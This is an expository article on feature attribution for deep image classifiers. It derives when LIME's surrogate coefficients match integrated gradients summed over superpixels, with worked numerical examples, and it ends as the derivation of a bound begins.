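# When integrated gradients approximate local surrogate explanations of deep networks

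## What are integrated gradients and local surrogate explanations?

Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by how much each contributed to one output of a trained model. For example, an image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a number for every class on its list, such as "lion" or "reflex camera". If a photograph gets 0.95 for "lion", an attribution method gives each pixel or patch of pixels a score that is positive if it raised the lion number, negative if it lowered it, and about zero if it made no difference. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over the picture, to check whether the prediction depends on the lion or on something else that often appears in photographs of lions. Integrated gradients and LIME are two popular ways to compute such scores, and they work so differently that any agreement between them needs explaining.

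Let $f(x)$ be the network's output for one class, a single number, where $x=(x_1,\dots,x_D)$ is the input. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so $D$ is 268,203 for a picture of 299 by 299 pixels. Measuring how much a feature $x_u$ contributed to the output also requires a reference input that represents the feature's absence. This reference input is called the baseline, $x'$, and for images it is often an all-black picture.

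If $f$ were linear, $f(x)=b+\sum_u w_u x_u$, the natural measure of feature $u$'s contribution would be $w_u(x_u-x'_u)$, its coefficient times its difference from the baseline. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that this product is sensible because a feature scores high only if it differs from its reference value and the output is sensitive to it. A deep network has no coefficient $w_u$, so integrated gradients and local surrogates find a substitute for it in different ways.

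### Integrated gradients

The obvious stand-in is the gradient. Its entry for feature $u$, the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_u$, is the rate at which the output changes when $x_u$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. For a linear function, this is $w_u$. For a network, it can be badly misleading, because the function may be flat near the input even if it changes elsewhere. For example, let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ is $t$ for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so a score based on the gradient at that point assigns $x$ zero, even though the rise in output was due entirely to $x$.

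Real networks do this too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined a photograph that the GoogleNet image network scored 0.9938 for "reflex camera". Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those pixels, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. They then took thirty random pictures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its original value. For every picture, the score of the top class flattened out well before full brightness, and for most it did so at about a fifth of full brightness.

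Part of the reason is the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns raw class scores (logits) into probabilities that add up to one. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) show in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* that if the class has probability $p$, the gradient of $p$ contains the gradient of the class's own logit multiplied by $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.006 at $p=0.9938$, roughly forty times smaller. The other classes' logits also enter the derivative, but their factors shrink too, since the other probabilities add up to only $1-p$. So a network that gives a probability near 1 has a small gradient almost by construction. The softmax isn't the only cause, because in the GoogleNet experiment the logits and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too.

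Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round the flat region by averaging the gradient over the whole straight line from the baseline to the input. The integrated gradient of feature $u$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_u = (x_u-x'_u)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha .$$

With a black baseline, the line is the picture fading in from black, with all pixels changing at the same pace. In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the difference from the baseline, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

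Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a deep network, so implementations use a Riemann sum, the plain average of the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u \approx (x_u-x'_u)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives all $D$ partial derivatives at a point, so $m$ points take $m$ passes, however many pixels there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network they describe as highly nonlinear.

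The scores have a useful property called completeness: they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_{u=1}^{D}\mathrm{IG}_u = f(x)-f(x').$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the line from $x'$ to $x$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)=\sum_u (x_u-x'_u)\,\partial f/\partial x_u$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score. A score of 0.1 accounts for a change of 0.1 in the output. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic. If the scores do not roughly add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, then $m$ is too small.

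Averaging does not remove the flat region from the calculation. Miglani and colleagues computed integrated gradients of the logit for 2,500 ImageNet pictures and split the line at the point where the logit had made 90% of its climb. In the network Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along on average. The remaining stretch, where the logit hardly moved, still produced scores about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the climb. This is consistent with completeness because individual gradients in the flat stretch can be far from zero while their positive and negative contributions nearly cancel when added up. A large share of an integrated-gradients map can therefore come from parts of the line where the output barely changes.

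### Local surrogates and LIME

A local surrogate method finds a substitute for $w_u$ without using derivatives. It alters the input in many ways, records the network's output each time, and fits a simple model (here always a linear one) to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without knowledge of its internals. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe the image version as the software runs it by default, which differs in places from the original description.

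LIME first divides the picture into $d$ superpixels $J_1,\dots,J_d$, which are patches of similar and usually adjacent pixels. A standard algorithm called quickshift forms the patches by grouping pixels by colour and position. An ordinary photograph yields about 60 to 100 patches, and LIME treats each one as a single feature.

LIME then creates a replacement image, which supplies the pixel values for any superpixel it removes. By default, it fills each superpixel with that superpixel's average colour, but the user can choose one fixed colour instead, such as black. The replacement image does the same job as the baseline in integrated gradients, so both can be written as $x'$. It matters a good deal whether the two methods use the same $x'$.

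LIME then draws $n$ random masks, 1,000 by default. A mask $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ is a list of zeros and ones, and each entry is an independent coin flip. The mask gives an altered copy $x(z)$ of the picture, in which superpixel $j$ keeps its pixels if $z_j=1$ and takes those of the replacement image if $z_j=0$:

$$x(z)_u = z_j\,x_u+(1-z_j)\,x'_u \quad\text{for } u\in J_j .$$

The network scores every copy. With fair coins, a typical copy is missing about half of its patches, so it differs substantially from the original picture.

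To make the fit local, LIME gives each copy a weight that falls as more patches go missing. If a mask removes $s$ of the $d$ superpixels, its weight is

$$\pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. The expression in the large brackets comes from the cosine distance between the mask and the all-ones mask. It is worth putting numbers in. A copy that has lost a quarter of its patches gets weight 0.87, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters gets 0.14. "Local" is therefore a rather generous word for what happens at the default setting.

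The last computation is a weighted linear regression of the network's outputs on the masks. LIME finds the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z_i)\Big(f(x(z_i))-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The final term penalises large coefficients, which makes this a ridge regression, with $\lambda=1$ by default. Garreau and Mardaoui set $\lambda$ to zero in their analysis because, with 1,000 copies and at most about a hundred superpixels, the penalty is small compared with the sum of squares. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is LIME's score for superpixel $j$. The user normally sees the original photograph with the superpixels of the five largest positive coefficients highlighted.

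The documentation of the LIME package lists the same defaults. Ribeiro and colleagues originally used the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) to select a fixed number of superpixels, then ran least squares on those instead. Results for "LIME" can therefore come from somewhat different procedures. Because the masks are random, two runs on the same picture also give slightly different coefficients, but the differences shrink as $n$ grows.

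This regression does not force the coefficients to sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, so LIME lacks completeness in general. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which uses the same regression without the penalty and with different weights. A mask with $k$ ones gets weight $(d-1)/\big[\binom{d}{k}k(d-k)\big]$. This weight is infinite for the full and empty masks, so the fit must match $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ exactly. The resulting coefficients equal the Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features.

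### Why compare them, and how

Whether the two methods agree matters in practice because they have different requirements. Integrated gradients require access to the network's gradients, which someone who can only send pictures to a company's server does not have. Samek and colleagues observe that methods that remove parts of the input and watch the output, as LIME does, work without that access. But they need many more evaluations. Garreau and Mardaoui count 1,000 queries for a default LIME run, against 20 gradients for a Riemann sum that approximates integrated gradients. A gradient takes more computation than a query, so the saving is less than fiftyfold, but it is still large. If the two methods gave the same answer, anyone with the gradients could get LIME's explanation with much less computation, and anyone without them could use LIME's coefficients to estimate integrated gradients.

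Before comparing, one has to bring the scores to the same units. Integrated gradients give a score for every one of the $D$ pixel values and LIME gives one per superpixel. The natural step is to add up the former within each patch,

$$\mathrm{IG}(J_j)=\sum_{u\in J_j}\mathrm{IG}_u ,$$

and set $\mathrm{IG}(J_j)$ beside $\beta_j$. The patch totals keep completeness, since every pixel belongs to exactly one patch.

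Two measures of agreement are common. The Jaccard index compares short lists, say the five top superpixels of each method: it is the number of items the lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with three items in common have a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43, and with four in common 4/6, or 0.67. For a picture with 60 superpixels, five picked at random would score about 0.05 against a fixed five. A rank correlation uses all the superpixels. Spearman's version replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. When there are no ties this is

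$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j \delta_j^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

with $\delta_j$ the difference between the two ranks of superpixel $j$. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The Jaccard index ignores the order within the lists and everything outside them. Neither measure looks at the sizes of the scores, so one method could return values three times as large as the other's and still get a perfect mark on both.

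There is no obvious reason to expect integrated gradients and LIME to agree closely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients all produce an explanation of the same form, an offset plus one coefficient for each feature that is present, but compute the coefficients differently. Integrated gradients are computed from images in which every patch has faded to the same degree, while LIME uses images in which some patches are at full strength and others are completely gone. The two sets share only the original image and the baseline. For a linear $f$ this makes no difference, because the coefficients $w_u$ are the same everywhere. A trained deep network is not linear, so the question is when $\beta_j$ and $\mathrm{IG}(J_j)$ are still equal, or close enough to use one in place of the other.

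## What does LIME compute when it draws many samples?

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run and integrated gradients do not, so comparing them requires fixed values that LIME's coefficients scatter around. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that these values exist and found a formula for them. For a linear function, the formula gives exactly the sum of the integrated gradients over each patch.

### The coefficients settle on a limit

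To simplify the problem, the proof drops the ridge penalty and assumes that the model's output never exceeds some constant $M$ in absolute value when all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The second assumption is hardly restrictive. A class probability never exceeds 1, and Garreau and Mardaoui point out in slides from 2022 that one can always restrict the inputs to a range on which the model is bounded. Dropping the penalty needs more discussion, which comes below.

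Without the penalty, weighted least squares has an explicit solution. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row per mask (a 1 for the intercept, then the mask's zeros and ones), $W$ the diagonal matrix of weights, and $y$ the list of the network's outputs. The coefficients of a run with $n$ copies are

$$\hat\beta=\Big(\tfrac1n Z^\top W Z\Big)^{-1}\,\tfrac1n Z^\top W y .$$

Each entry of the two bracketed quantities, $\tfrac1n Z^\top WZ$ and $\tfrac1n Z^\top Wy$, is an average of $n$ independent draws of a bounded random variable. These averages converge as $n$ grows, so $\hat\beta$ does too. Its limit $\beta^f$, the vector of limit coefficients, depends on the function $f$, the picture, the superpixels, the replacement image and the bandwidth, but not on the random draws.

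The theorem also says how many copies guarantee a given accuracy. For outputs between 0 and 1, the distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta^f$ is below $\epsilon$ (at most 1) with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2^{21}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^{2}}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

At the default bandwidth $\nu=0.25$, the exponential alone is $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$. With 60 superpixels, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the whole expression comes to about $3\times10^{49}$ copies, whereas LIME draws 1,000 by default. The theorem therefore shows that a limit exists, but it doesn't help in choosing a sample size.

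Most of that number comes from worst-case reasoning. To bound how much the matrix inverse amplifies small errors, the proof replaces every weight with the smallest one possible, $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$, which belongs to a copy with every patch removed. At the default bandwidth this weight is 0.0003, compared with 0.50 for a copy with half its patches removed. The factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is the reciprocal of the smallest weight, raised to the eighth power. Even if 0.50 replaced the smallest weight, the bound would require about $10^{24}$ copies because of the $d^7$ and the large constant. Garreau and Mardaoui doubt that this kind of proof can give a much smaller number.

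The textbook standard error is a more useful estimate of the noise. If $r$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the linear fit misses, the random error in one coefficient is roughly $2r/\sqrt n$, because a fair coin has variance ¼ and the default weights vary little from copy to copy. With $r=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is about 0.006. That hardly matters for a coefficient of 0.2, but it can easily reorder patches with coefficients near 0.01.

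Garreau and Mardaoui ignore the penalty because they consider it too small to matter. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, argue that at the default bandwidth the weights are so small that the penalty dominates and pushes all coefficients towards zero. The two papers disagree because they weight the copies differently. Tan and colleagues give a copy with $s$ missing patches the weight $e^{-s/\nu^2}$. With 20 superpixels, a copy missing one patch gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and a copy missing ten gets about $10^{-70}$. The cosine-distance rule that Garreau and Mardaoui analyse gives the same two copies weights of 0.995 and 0.50.

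Under the cosine rule, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by a little under 1%. A thousand copies with weights of about 0.50 contribute roughly $1{,}000\times0.50\times0.25=125$ to the term that determines each coefficient, and the penalty adds 1.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much LIME varies from run to run. They ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 ImageNet pictures, using the network ResNet-18, and compared the lists of the top 20 superpixels. The Jaccard index between runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 copies. It is unclear how much of this variation carries over to cosine weights. Some variation is expected anyway, because the top 20 of 60 or so superpixels include some with small coefficients.

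### A formula for the limit

The matrix in the explicit solution has a very simple limit. The masks treat all superpixels alike, so only three different numbers appear in it: the average weight $\alpha_0=\mathbb E[\pi]$, the average $\alpha_1=\mathbb E[\pi z_j]$ that counts only masks which keep one given patch, and $\alpha_2=\mathbb E[\pi z_jz_k]$, which counts only masks that keep two. Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over all random masks. Garreau and Mardaoui invert this matrix by hand and get

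$$\beta^f_j=\frac1{c}\Big(\sigma_1\,\mathbb E[\pi f]+\sigma_2\,\mathbb E[\pi z_j f]+\sigma_3\sum_{k\ne j}\mathbb E[\pi z_k f]\Big),$$

where $f$ stands for the output on the altered copy $x(z)$. The constants $c,\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\sigma_3$ depend only on the number of superpixels and the bandwidth.

LIME computes the weighted average of the network's output over all masks, the same average counting only the masks that keep patch $j$, and the corresponding average for every other patch. It then combines these averages using fixed multipliers. The network affects the result only through these averages. The formula holds for any bounded function, including products such as a detector that outputs 1 only when every pixel of a shape is bright.

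Subtracting the formula for patch $k$ from the one for patch $j$ cancels almost everything:

$$\beta^f_j-\beta^f_k=\frac{\mathbb E[\pi z_j f]-\mathbb E[\pi z_k f]}{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}.$$

The denominator is positive and the same for every pair, so the order of the superpixels depends only on $\mathbb E[\pi z_j f]$. The Jaccard index and Spearman's correlation use only this order. A superpixel ranks high if the copies that keep it score high on average.

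The formula also shows that the limit coefficients are linear in the model. Since $f$ appears only inside averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$\beta^{f+g}=\beta^f+\beta^g,\qquad \beta^{cf}=c\,\beta^f \quad\text{for any number } c.$$

If a model is a sum of parts, such as a random forest that adds up the outputs of its trees, LIME's explanation of the model is the sum of its explanations of the parts. This holds exactly for a finite number of samples if every part is evaluated on the same masks, because $\hat\beta$ is a fixed matrix times the outputs $y$. Integrated gradients are also linear in the model, because derivatives and integrals are linear. We can therefore split a network into a piece that is easy to analyse and a remainder, and study how the two methods explain each piece separately.

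### The large-bandwidth form

The multipliers make the general formula hard to read, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is very large. All weights then tend to 1, and the constants tend to $c=\tfrac14$, $\sigma_1=-\tfrac12$, $\sigma_2=1$ and $\sigma_3=0$, which leaves

$$\beta^f_j=4\Big(\mathbb E[z_jf]-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E[f]\Big).$$

Half of all masks keep patch $j$. So $\mathbb E[z_jf]$ is half the average output with the patch present, and $\mathbb E[f]$ is the midpoint between the average with it present and the average with it absent. Substituting both gives

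$$\beta^f_j=\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=0].$$

The coefficient of superpixel $j$ is the mean output with $j$ present minus the mean output with it absent, where each other superpixel is present or absent at random. This is the Banzhaf value from game theory. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that an unweighted regression over all $2^d$ masks returns it exactly. In the proof, presence is coded as $+\tfrac12$ and absence as $-\tfrac12$. Any two superpixels then have the same value in exactly half of the masks, so the columns of the regression are uncorrelated and each coefficient depends only on its own column.

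They also prove that a much more practical sample size is enough in this unweighted case. For a fixed accuracy, it grows only like $d\log d$. The accuracy is relative to the size of the true values and gets worse the further the function is from additive. In their tests, 20 evaluations per feature were enough on all eight datasets. With about 2,000 evaluations on a dataset with 101 features, the median squared error was 0.0008 of the squared size of the true values, which is a relative error of about 3%. Plain LIME should do somewhat worse, because their method draws masks in complementary pairs, which helps a little.

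For photographs, the large-bandwidth form is fairly close to what LIME does by default, even though the default bandwidth is only 0.25. The number of patches that a random mask removes follows a binomial distribution, and with 60 superpixels about 97% of masks remove between 22 and 38 of them. The default weights fall from 0.72 to 0.29 over that range, so copies with fewer missing patches count only mildly more. This weighting lowers the average share of missing patches from 50% to about 49%.

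Hardly any of these copies resemble the original picture. The chance that a mask removes six patches or fewer, a tenth of the picture, is about one in 20 billion. In Tan and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet, a typical copy lies about $0.7\lVert x\rVert$ from the input $x$ in pixel space, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the input's distance from an all-black picture. This is about the distance expected when removed patches are replaced with black, because blacking out half of the picture removes about half of its squared length, and $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$.

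So the default limit coefficients mostly describe how the network responds to images with about half their patches missing. If the network recognises nothing in most of these images, the regression has little variation to fit. For this reason, *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) recommends plotting the outputs against the number of missing patches, and warns that explanations are poor when the outputs do not cover their full range.

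A much smaller bandwidth would make LIME local in the ordinary sense. As $\nu$ goes to zero, only the intact picture and the copies with a single missing patch keep any influence on the fit. That leaves $d+1$ outputs for $d+1$ unknowns, so the limit coefficient becomes

$$\beta^f_j\;\to\; f(x)-f(x\text{ with only patch } j\text{ removed}).$$

But fair coin flips almost never produce such masks, so the number of copies LIME needs grows very quickly as the bandwidth shrinks, although the theorem greatly overestimates that number at a bandwidth of 0.25.

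### Linear functions

For a linear function $f(x)=b+\sum_u w_ux_u$ all these versions of LIME coincide. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that

$$\beta^f_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}w_u\,(x_u-x'_u)$$

at every bandwidth. They get there by putting $f$ into the general formula and simplifying, but there is a more direct route. In an altered copy, pixel $u$ of patch $j$ has the value $x'_u+z_j(x_u-x'_u)$. The output on that copy is therefore

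$$f(x(z))=b+\sum_u w_ux'_u+\sum_{j=1}^d z_j\sum_{u\in J_j}w_u(x_u-x'_u)=f(x')+\sum_{j=1}^d z_jA_j ,$$

where $A_j$ is short for the inner sum. This is already a linear function of the mask. LIME fits an intercept plus one coefficient per patch, so the choice $\beta_0=f(x')$ and $\beta_j=A_j$ reproduces every output with no error at all. The weighted sum of squares is then zero, and it cannot go lower. Since the weights multiply errors that are all zero, the bandwidth has no effect.

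The argument proves slightly more than the theorem because it does not require a limit. Without the penalty, a finite run gives the exact answer as soon as the masks are varied enough to determine $d+1$ unknowns.

Integrated gradients give the same numbers. The gradient is $w_u$ everywhere on the line, so $\mathrm{IG}_u=w_u(x_u-x'_u)$, and summing these over a patch gives $A_j$. A Riemann sum with a single point computes the integral exactly.

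A picture with four pixels is enough to see both calculations. Let

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_1+0.2x_2-0.4x_3+0.3x_4,$$

let the input be $x=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0.5,\,1.0)$, and let the replacement be a uniform dark grey, $x'=(0.2,\,0.2,\,0.2,\,0.2)$. The first superpixel consists of pixels 1 and 2, the second of pixels 3 and 4. There are only four masks:

| Mask | Altered copy | Output | Weight at $\nu=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
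| (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.72 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.0003 |

The surrogate $0.22+0.38z_1+0.12z_2$ matches all four outputs, so LIME's coefficients are 0.38 and 0.12 whatever the weights. The large-bandwidth formula gives the same coefficients. The mean output is $(0.72+0.60)/2=0.66$ with the first patch present and $(0.34+0.22)/2=0.28$ with it absent, a difference of 0.38. For the second patch, the means are 0.53 and 0.41, a difference of 0.12.

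For integrated gradients, multiply each pixel's coefficient by its difference from the grey. The four scores are

$$0.5\times0.6=0.30,\quad 0.2\times0.4=0.08,\quad -0.4\times0.3=-0.12,\quad 0.3\times0.8=0.24.$$

They add up to 0.38 in the first patch and 0.12 in the second. The second sum hides the fact that one pixel has a negative value and the other a positive one, which partly cancel.

Garreau and Mardaoui checked the linear result on a handwritten digit, using LIME's default settings, including the penalty, and a linear function whose coefficients grew towards the lower right corner. LIME's coefficients matched the prediction in five runs. One superpixel in that corner was entirely black, and the replacement was also black, so LIME gave it a score of zero even though the function had large coefficients there. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would also give it a score of zero.

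In the linear case, LIME also satisfies completeness. The intercept equals $f(x')$ and the coefficients add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so the surrogate's value at the original picture is exactly $f(x)$. This equality generally does not hold for ordinary models. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, compared LIME with linear explanations that must reproduce the model's output at the input, and found that LIME systematically missed that output.

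The coefficients are also no longer independent of the bandwidth. On a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants with 20 features each, *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that a slight change of bandwidth could alter LIME's coefficients considerably, and 20% of them changed sign. That percentage does not carry over to images, because LIME generates its samples differently for tables, but the same problem occurs there. In the 2022 slides, Garreau and Mardaoui vary the bandwidth between 0 and 1 for the image network Inception-v3, with ten runs at each value, and the coefficient of the superpixel they follow changes sign. If a coefficient changes with the bandwidth by more than the sampling noise, the network's output is not a linear function of the mask.

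## How does linearising the network turn LIME into integrated gradients?

For a linear function, LIME's coefficients equal the integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. A network is not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui linked the two methods by replacing it with a linear function between the baseline and the input and applying this result to that function. If the function's slope with respect to pixel $u$ is $s_u$, LIME's coefficient for superpixel $j$ is $\sum_{u\in J_j}s_u(x_u-x'_u)$, so a badly chosen slope gives a bad explanation of the network.

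A network with two inputs and one rectified unit is enough to compare the choices:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;0.8x_1+0.6x_2)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-0.8x_1-0.6x_2).$$

The input is $(1,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and each feature is its own superpixel. The output rises until the weighted sum reaches 1 and stays flat after that. At the input the sum is 1.4, well inside the flat part. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same network with both coefficients equal to 1. There, integrated gradients and large-bandwidth LIME both give each feature ½. With unequal coefficients, the two methods give slightly different attributions.

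### The tangent at the input

The standard linear approximation is the first-order Taylor expansion, or tangent, at the input:

$$T(y)=f(x)+\sum_u\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_u}(y_u-x_u).$$

LIME applied to $T$ gives each patch the sum, over its pixels, of the gradient times the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this is gradient times input, a well-known attribution method. In the example, the gradient at $(1,1)$ is $(0,0)$, so the tangent is the constant 1 and both features score zero. LIME applied to the network itself gives them 0.6 and 0.4 at large bandwidth.

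Garreau and Mardaoui have two objections to the tangent, and both apply here. First, saturation can leave the gradient at the input close to zero. Second, a tangent is accurate near the point where it touches the function, but LIME's default copies are far from that point because they have lost about half their patches. For a smooth network, the error of the tangent at a copy $y$ is roughly $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta=y-x$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $x$, so the error grows with the square of the distance. In a network of rectified units, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the error comes from kinks between $x$ and $y$, which don't affect any derivative at $x$.

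Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a single gradient in language models. They replaced the activity of one internal component, such as an attention head, with its value on an altered prompt, and recorded the change in the output. They then estimated that change in two ways, from one gradient and from the average of gradients at ten points between the two activity values. They measured error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must name the person who receives an object, the error was 18.1% with one gradient and 3.3% with the average.

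The gain was smaller on factual questions to Gemma-2-2B, where averaging lowered the error only from 51.7% to 40.6%. By completeness, an exact integral would have no error here, so the remaining error must come from the ten-point sum or from a mismatch between the component that was replaced and the one that was differentiated. Adding the second-order term at the starting point helped on most tasks, but for Pythia-410M on the naming task it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, because the step was too long for the Taylor expansion to be accurate.

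### The plane with the averaged slope

Integrated gradients already contain a better slope. Write

$$g_u=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_u}\,d\alpha$$

for the gradient averaged along the line from baseline to input, so that $\mathrm{IG}_u=(x_u-x'_u)\,g_u$. The linearised network with this slope is

$$P(y)=f(x')+\sum_u g_u\,(y_u-x'_u).$$

By construction, $P$ equals $f$ at the baseline. At the input, the sum on the right becomes the sum of all the integrated gradients, which equals $f(x)-f(x')$ by completeness, so $P(x)=f(x)$ as well. The tangent generally matches the network at only one of these two points. In the example, it gives 1 at the baseline, where the network gives 0.

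However, more than one plane can match at both ends. In the example, every plane $s_1y_1+s_2y_2$ with $s_1+s_2=1$ does, including one that gives all the credit to the first feature. The averaged gradient is the one constant vector with the smallest mean squared distance from the gradients along the line, because a mean minimises the mean squared deviation.

That property concerns only the line. The line is the diagonal of the box of all images in which every pixel lies between its baseline and input values, and LIME's altered copies are corners of this box. Nothing so far guarantees that $P$ is close to $f$ at any corner other than the baseline and the input.

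Since $P$ is linear, LIME's coefficients for it follow from the formula for linear functions, with $g_u$ as the slope:

$$\beta^P_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}g_u(x_u-x'_u)=\mathrm{IG}(J_j).$$

LIME's explanation of the averaged plane is therefore exactly the sum of integrated gradients over each superpixel, at any bandwidth. The only approximation is using $P$ instead of $f$.

In the example, the gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$ until $\alpha=5/7$, where $1.4\alpha=1$, and zero after that. The average gradient is therefore $\tfrac57(0.8,0.6)=(0.571,0.429)$. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so these averages are also the integrated gradients, and they add up to 1, as completeness requires. They are close to LIME's 0.6 and 0.4, while gradient times input gives zero for both features.

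### The gap is LIME's explanation of the residual

Let $r(y)=f(y)-P(y)$ be the residual, the part of the network's output that the averaged plane misses. LIME is linear in the model, so its explanation of $f=P+r$ is its explanation of $P$ plus its explanation of $r$. Hence

$$\beta^f_j-\mathrm{IG}(J_j)=\beta^r_j .$$

This is an exact statement at every bandwidth.

The residual $r$ has zero integrated gradients at every pixel, because its average gradient along the line is $g_u-g_u=0$. So $f$ and $P$ have the same integrated gradients. The residual changes LIME's coefficients only because LIME evaluates the network at corners off the diagonal.

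At large bandwidth, the gap has a simple form:

$$\beta^r_j=\mathbb E[r\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[r\mid z_j=0].$$

A large residual does no harm if it is equally large, on average, with patch $j$ present and with it absent. The example shows how much can cancel:

| Altered copy | Network | Tangent at input | Averaged plane | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.571 | 0.229 |
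| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.429 | 0.171 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network's mean output is 0.9 with the first feature present and 0.3 with it absent, so LIME's coefficient is 0.6. For the second feature, the means are 0.8 and 0.4, so the coefficient is 0.4. The mean residual is 0.114 with the first feature present and 0.086 with it absent. The difference of 0.029 equals the gap between LIME's coefficient of 0.600 and the integrated gradient of 0.571. For the second feature, these two means are swapped, so the gap is −0.029. The averaged plane is off by up to 0.229 at a corner, which is eight times the difference between the explanations.

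LIME's surrogate in this case is $0.1+0.6z_1+0.4z_2$. It differs from the network's output by 0.1 at every corner, too high at the two ends and too low at the other two corners. The averaged plane is exact at the two ends, so all its error is at the other two corners. Its total squared error over the four corners is about twice LIME's (0.082 against 0.040), but its slopes are almost the same.

The closeness depends on the bandwidth. At LIME's default of 0.25, the weighted regression on the same four copies gives about $(0.40,0.20)$, and the gap for the first feature becomes −0.171. The copy with both features removed has a weight of only 0.0003, so it barely affects the fit. LIME then returns roughly the drop in output when each feature is removed alone. In the symmetric version of the network, both drops are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues had this sort of failure in mind when they objected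 that a local surrogate is not guaranteed to escape the flat part of the function. A photograph with 60 patches is less prone to this failure at the same bandwidth, because nearly all of its copies are missing about half of their patches and have similar weights.

### A bound on the gap

Computing the size of the gap from the residual identity requires evaluating the network at many corners. The identity also leads to a bound on the gap in terms of how much the gradient varies. This bound is derived here rather than taken from the papers on either method.

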